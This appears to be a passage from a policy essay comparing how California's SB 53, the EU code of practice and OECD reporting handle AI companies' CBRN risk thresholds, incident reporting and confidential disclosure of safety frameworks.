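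Developers also have a financial interest in the result, because the company that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold earns money from releasing it. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons shortly before it assessed Mythos 5, which shows why outsiders might not want to rely on a company's own judgment.

The new laws partly address this problem. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. The EU code requires a log of how and why each version changed. Both rules would cover unexplained revisions like those SaferAI's reviewers criticised at Google DeepMind and xAI, but neither lets a regulator reject a new threshold merely because another company's is stricter.

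Most experts in the 2024 survey of AI thresholds wanted neither companies nor governments to set the thresholds alone, so how to divide the work is a more interesting question than which of the two should do it.

### Government harm levels with company tests

The government could set the level of harm and leave companies to work out which capabilities could cause it. California has done roughly this. SB 53 leaves "defining and assessing thresholds" to large developers, but those thresholds must identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A company that planned only for attacks killing thousands would be using too high a death toll. OpenAI's move from thousands of deaths to more than 50, at least for legal purposes, suggests that setting the level of harm in law works.

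The Californian figure of 50 casualties doesn't settle how a model's capability relates to harm. In the invented laboratory trial, five more beginners in every hundred succeed with a model than with a search engine alone. Two companies could both get this result and accept the Californian figure, yet disagree about whether the model could cause that much harm.

Company A assumes that one person a year will seriously attempt an attack, and that 1% of people who can do the laboratory task would go on to cause a catastrophe. It estimates that the model adds 0.0005 attacks a year (1 × 0.05 × 0.01), or one every 2,000 years. Company B assumes ten attempts a year and puts the share at 5%, so it estimates 0.025 added attacks a year (10 × 0.05 × 0.05), or one every 40 years. The second estimate is 50 times the first, although the model, the trial and the legal definition of harm are the same.

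Both companies would then have to decide whether their estimate is a "material" risk, which SB 53 doesn't define as a probability. A government could narrow the difference by publishing a maximum probability and standard assumptions about the number of attackers and their later chances of success. Intelligence agencies could probably estimate the number of attackers better than AI companies. The assumptions would still be very uncertain, but every company would use the same ones.

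A numerical harm level can also miss dangerous events. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) test reporting rules on ten incidents and variants of them. They praise the clarity of California's figures but point out that the figures exclude moderate harms and that the law has no provision for adding related incidents together. Ten separate chemical weapons attacks that each killed ten people would therefore not meet the figure, even if the same model had helped with all of them.

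Gomez and colleagues' more serious objection is that SB 53 generally requires developers to report catastrophic risks only once harm has resulted. A developer that discovers a user getting expert-level help with a weapon, but cannot see what the user did next, might not have to report it. They slightly misquote the law on a separate trigger, the theft of a model, by including property damage, but the enacted text supports their general point. The EU code does somewhat better, because a near miss can require a company to reassess its framework or update its report on the model.

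The researchers propose that companies immediately report help with a CBRN weapon, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox, however few cases they have. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because doctors can confirm smallpox with a test, whereas deciding that an answer amounted to weapons assistance requires the definition that is missing. The researchers' own scheme placed an alleged plot to use the poison ricin among the cases to discard. A list of events that companies must always report would therefore produce earlier warnings only if somebody had first defined those events.

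### Confidential definitions shared with governments

The other option is for companies to write detailed definitions and show them to a government without publishing them. The EU code already has such an arrangement. A company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also submit a report on each model, with test results and at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant evaluation. The public may see only a summary, and the company can remove anything from it that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its EU framework, so the AI Office may have a more precise CBRN threshold than anyone else outside the company.

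Confidential sharing largely answers the worry about helping attackers, although a central store of such documents would need strong protection. It also lets AI Office staff compare every signatory's thresholds and notice, for example, if one company measured its model against the tools of 2021 and another against its rivals' latest products.

A significant exception allows a company to redact its model report where the national security laws that apply to it require this. An American developer that tested a model with classified nuclear information might therefore be unable to show European officials the results. The arrangement would then be weakest on nuclear risks, where private companies most need a government's help.

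By contrast, California's SB 53 does not require a company that redacts its published framework to send the state the full version. The company must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. State officials receive confidential summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, but for a publicly released model, they may start with the same redacted document as everybody else.

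Confidential reporting does not create a common minimum, because the AI Office could read two incompatible thresholds and find that each company had justified its own. Researchers, customers and other governments also cannot check a definition that they are not allowed to read. The OECD reporting framework might make some of this information public. Two researchers from CeSIA point out in an OECD article that a company can reuse its EU evidence in a public Hiroshima report, which lets others compare its practices. But the 2025 questionnaire did not ask for a CBRN threshold, and the OECD bars confidential information from the reports.

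The AI Office could publish a comparison without naming companies or revealing test questions. It might report how many signatories measure how much a model helps beginners, which baselines they use and how much their probability estimates differ. This would give governments the evidence they need to decide whether a common threshold is feasible, while revealing very little that attackers could use.
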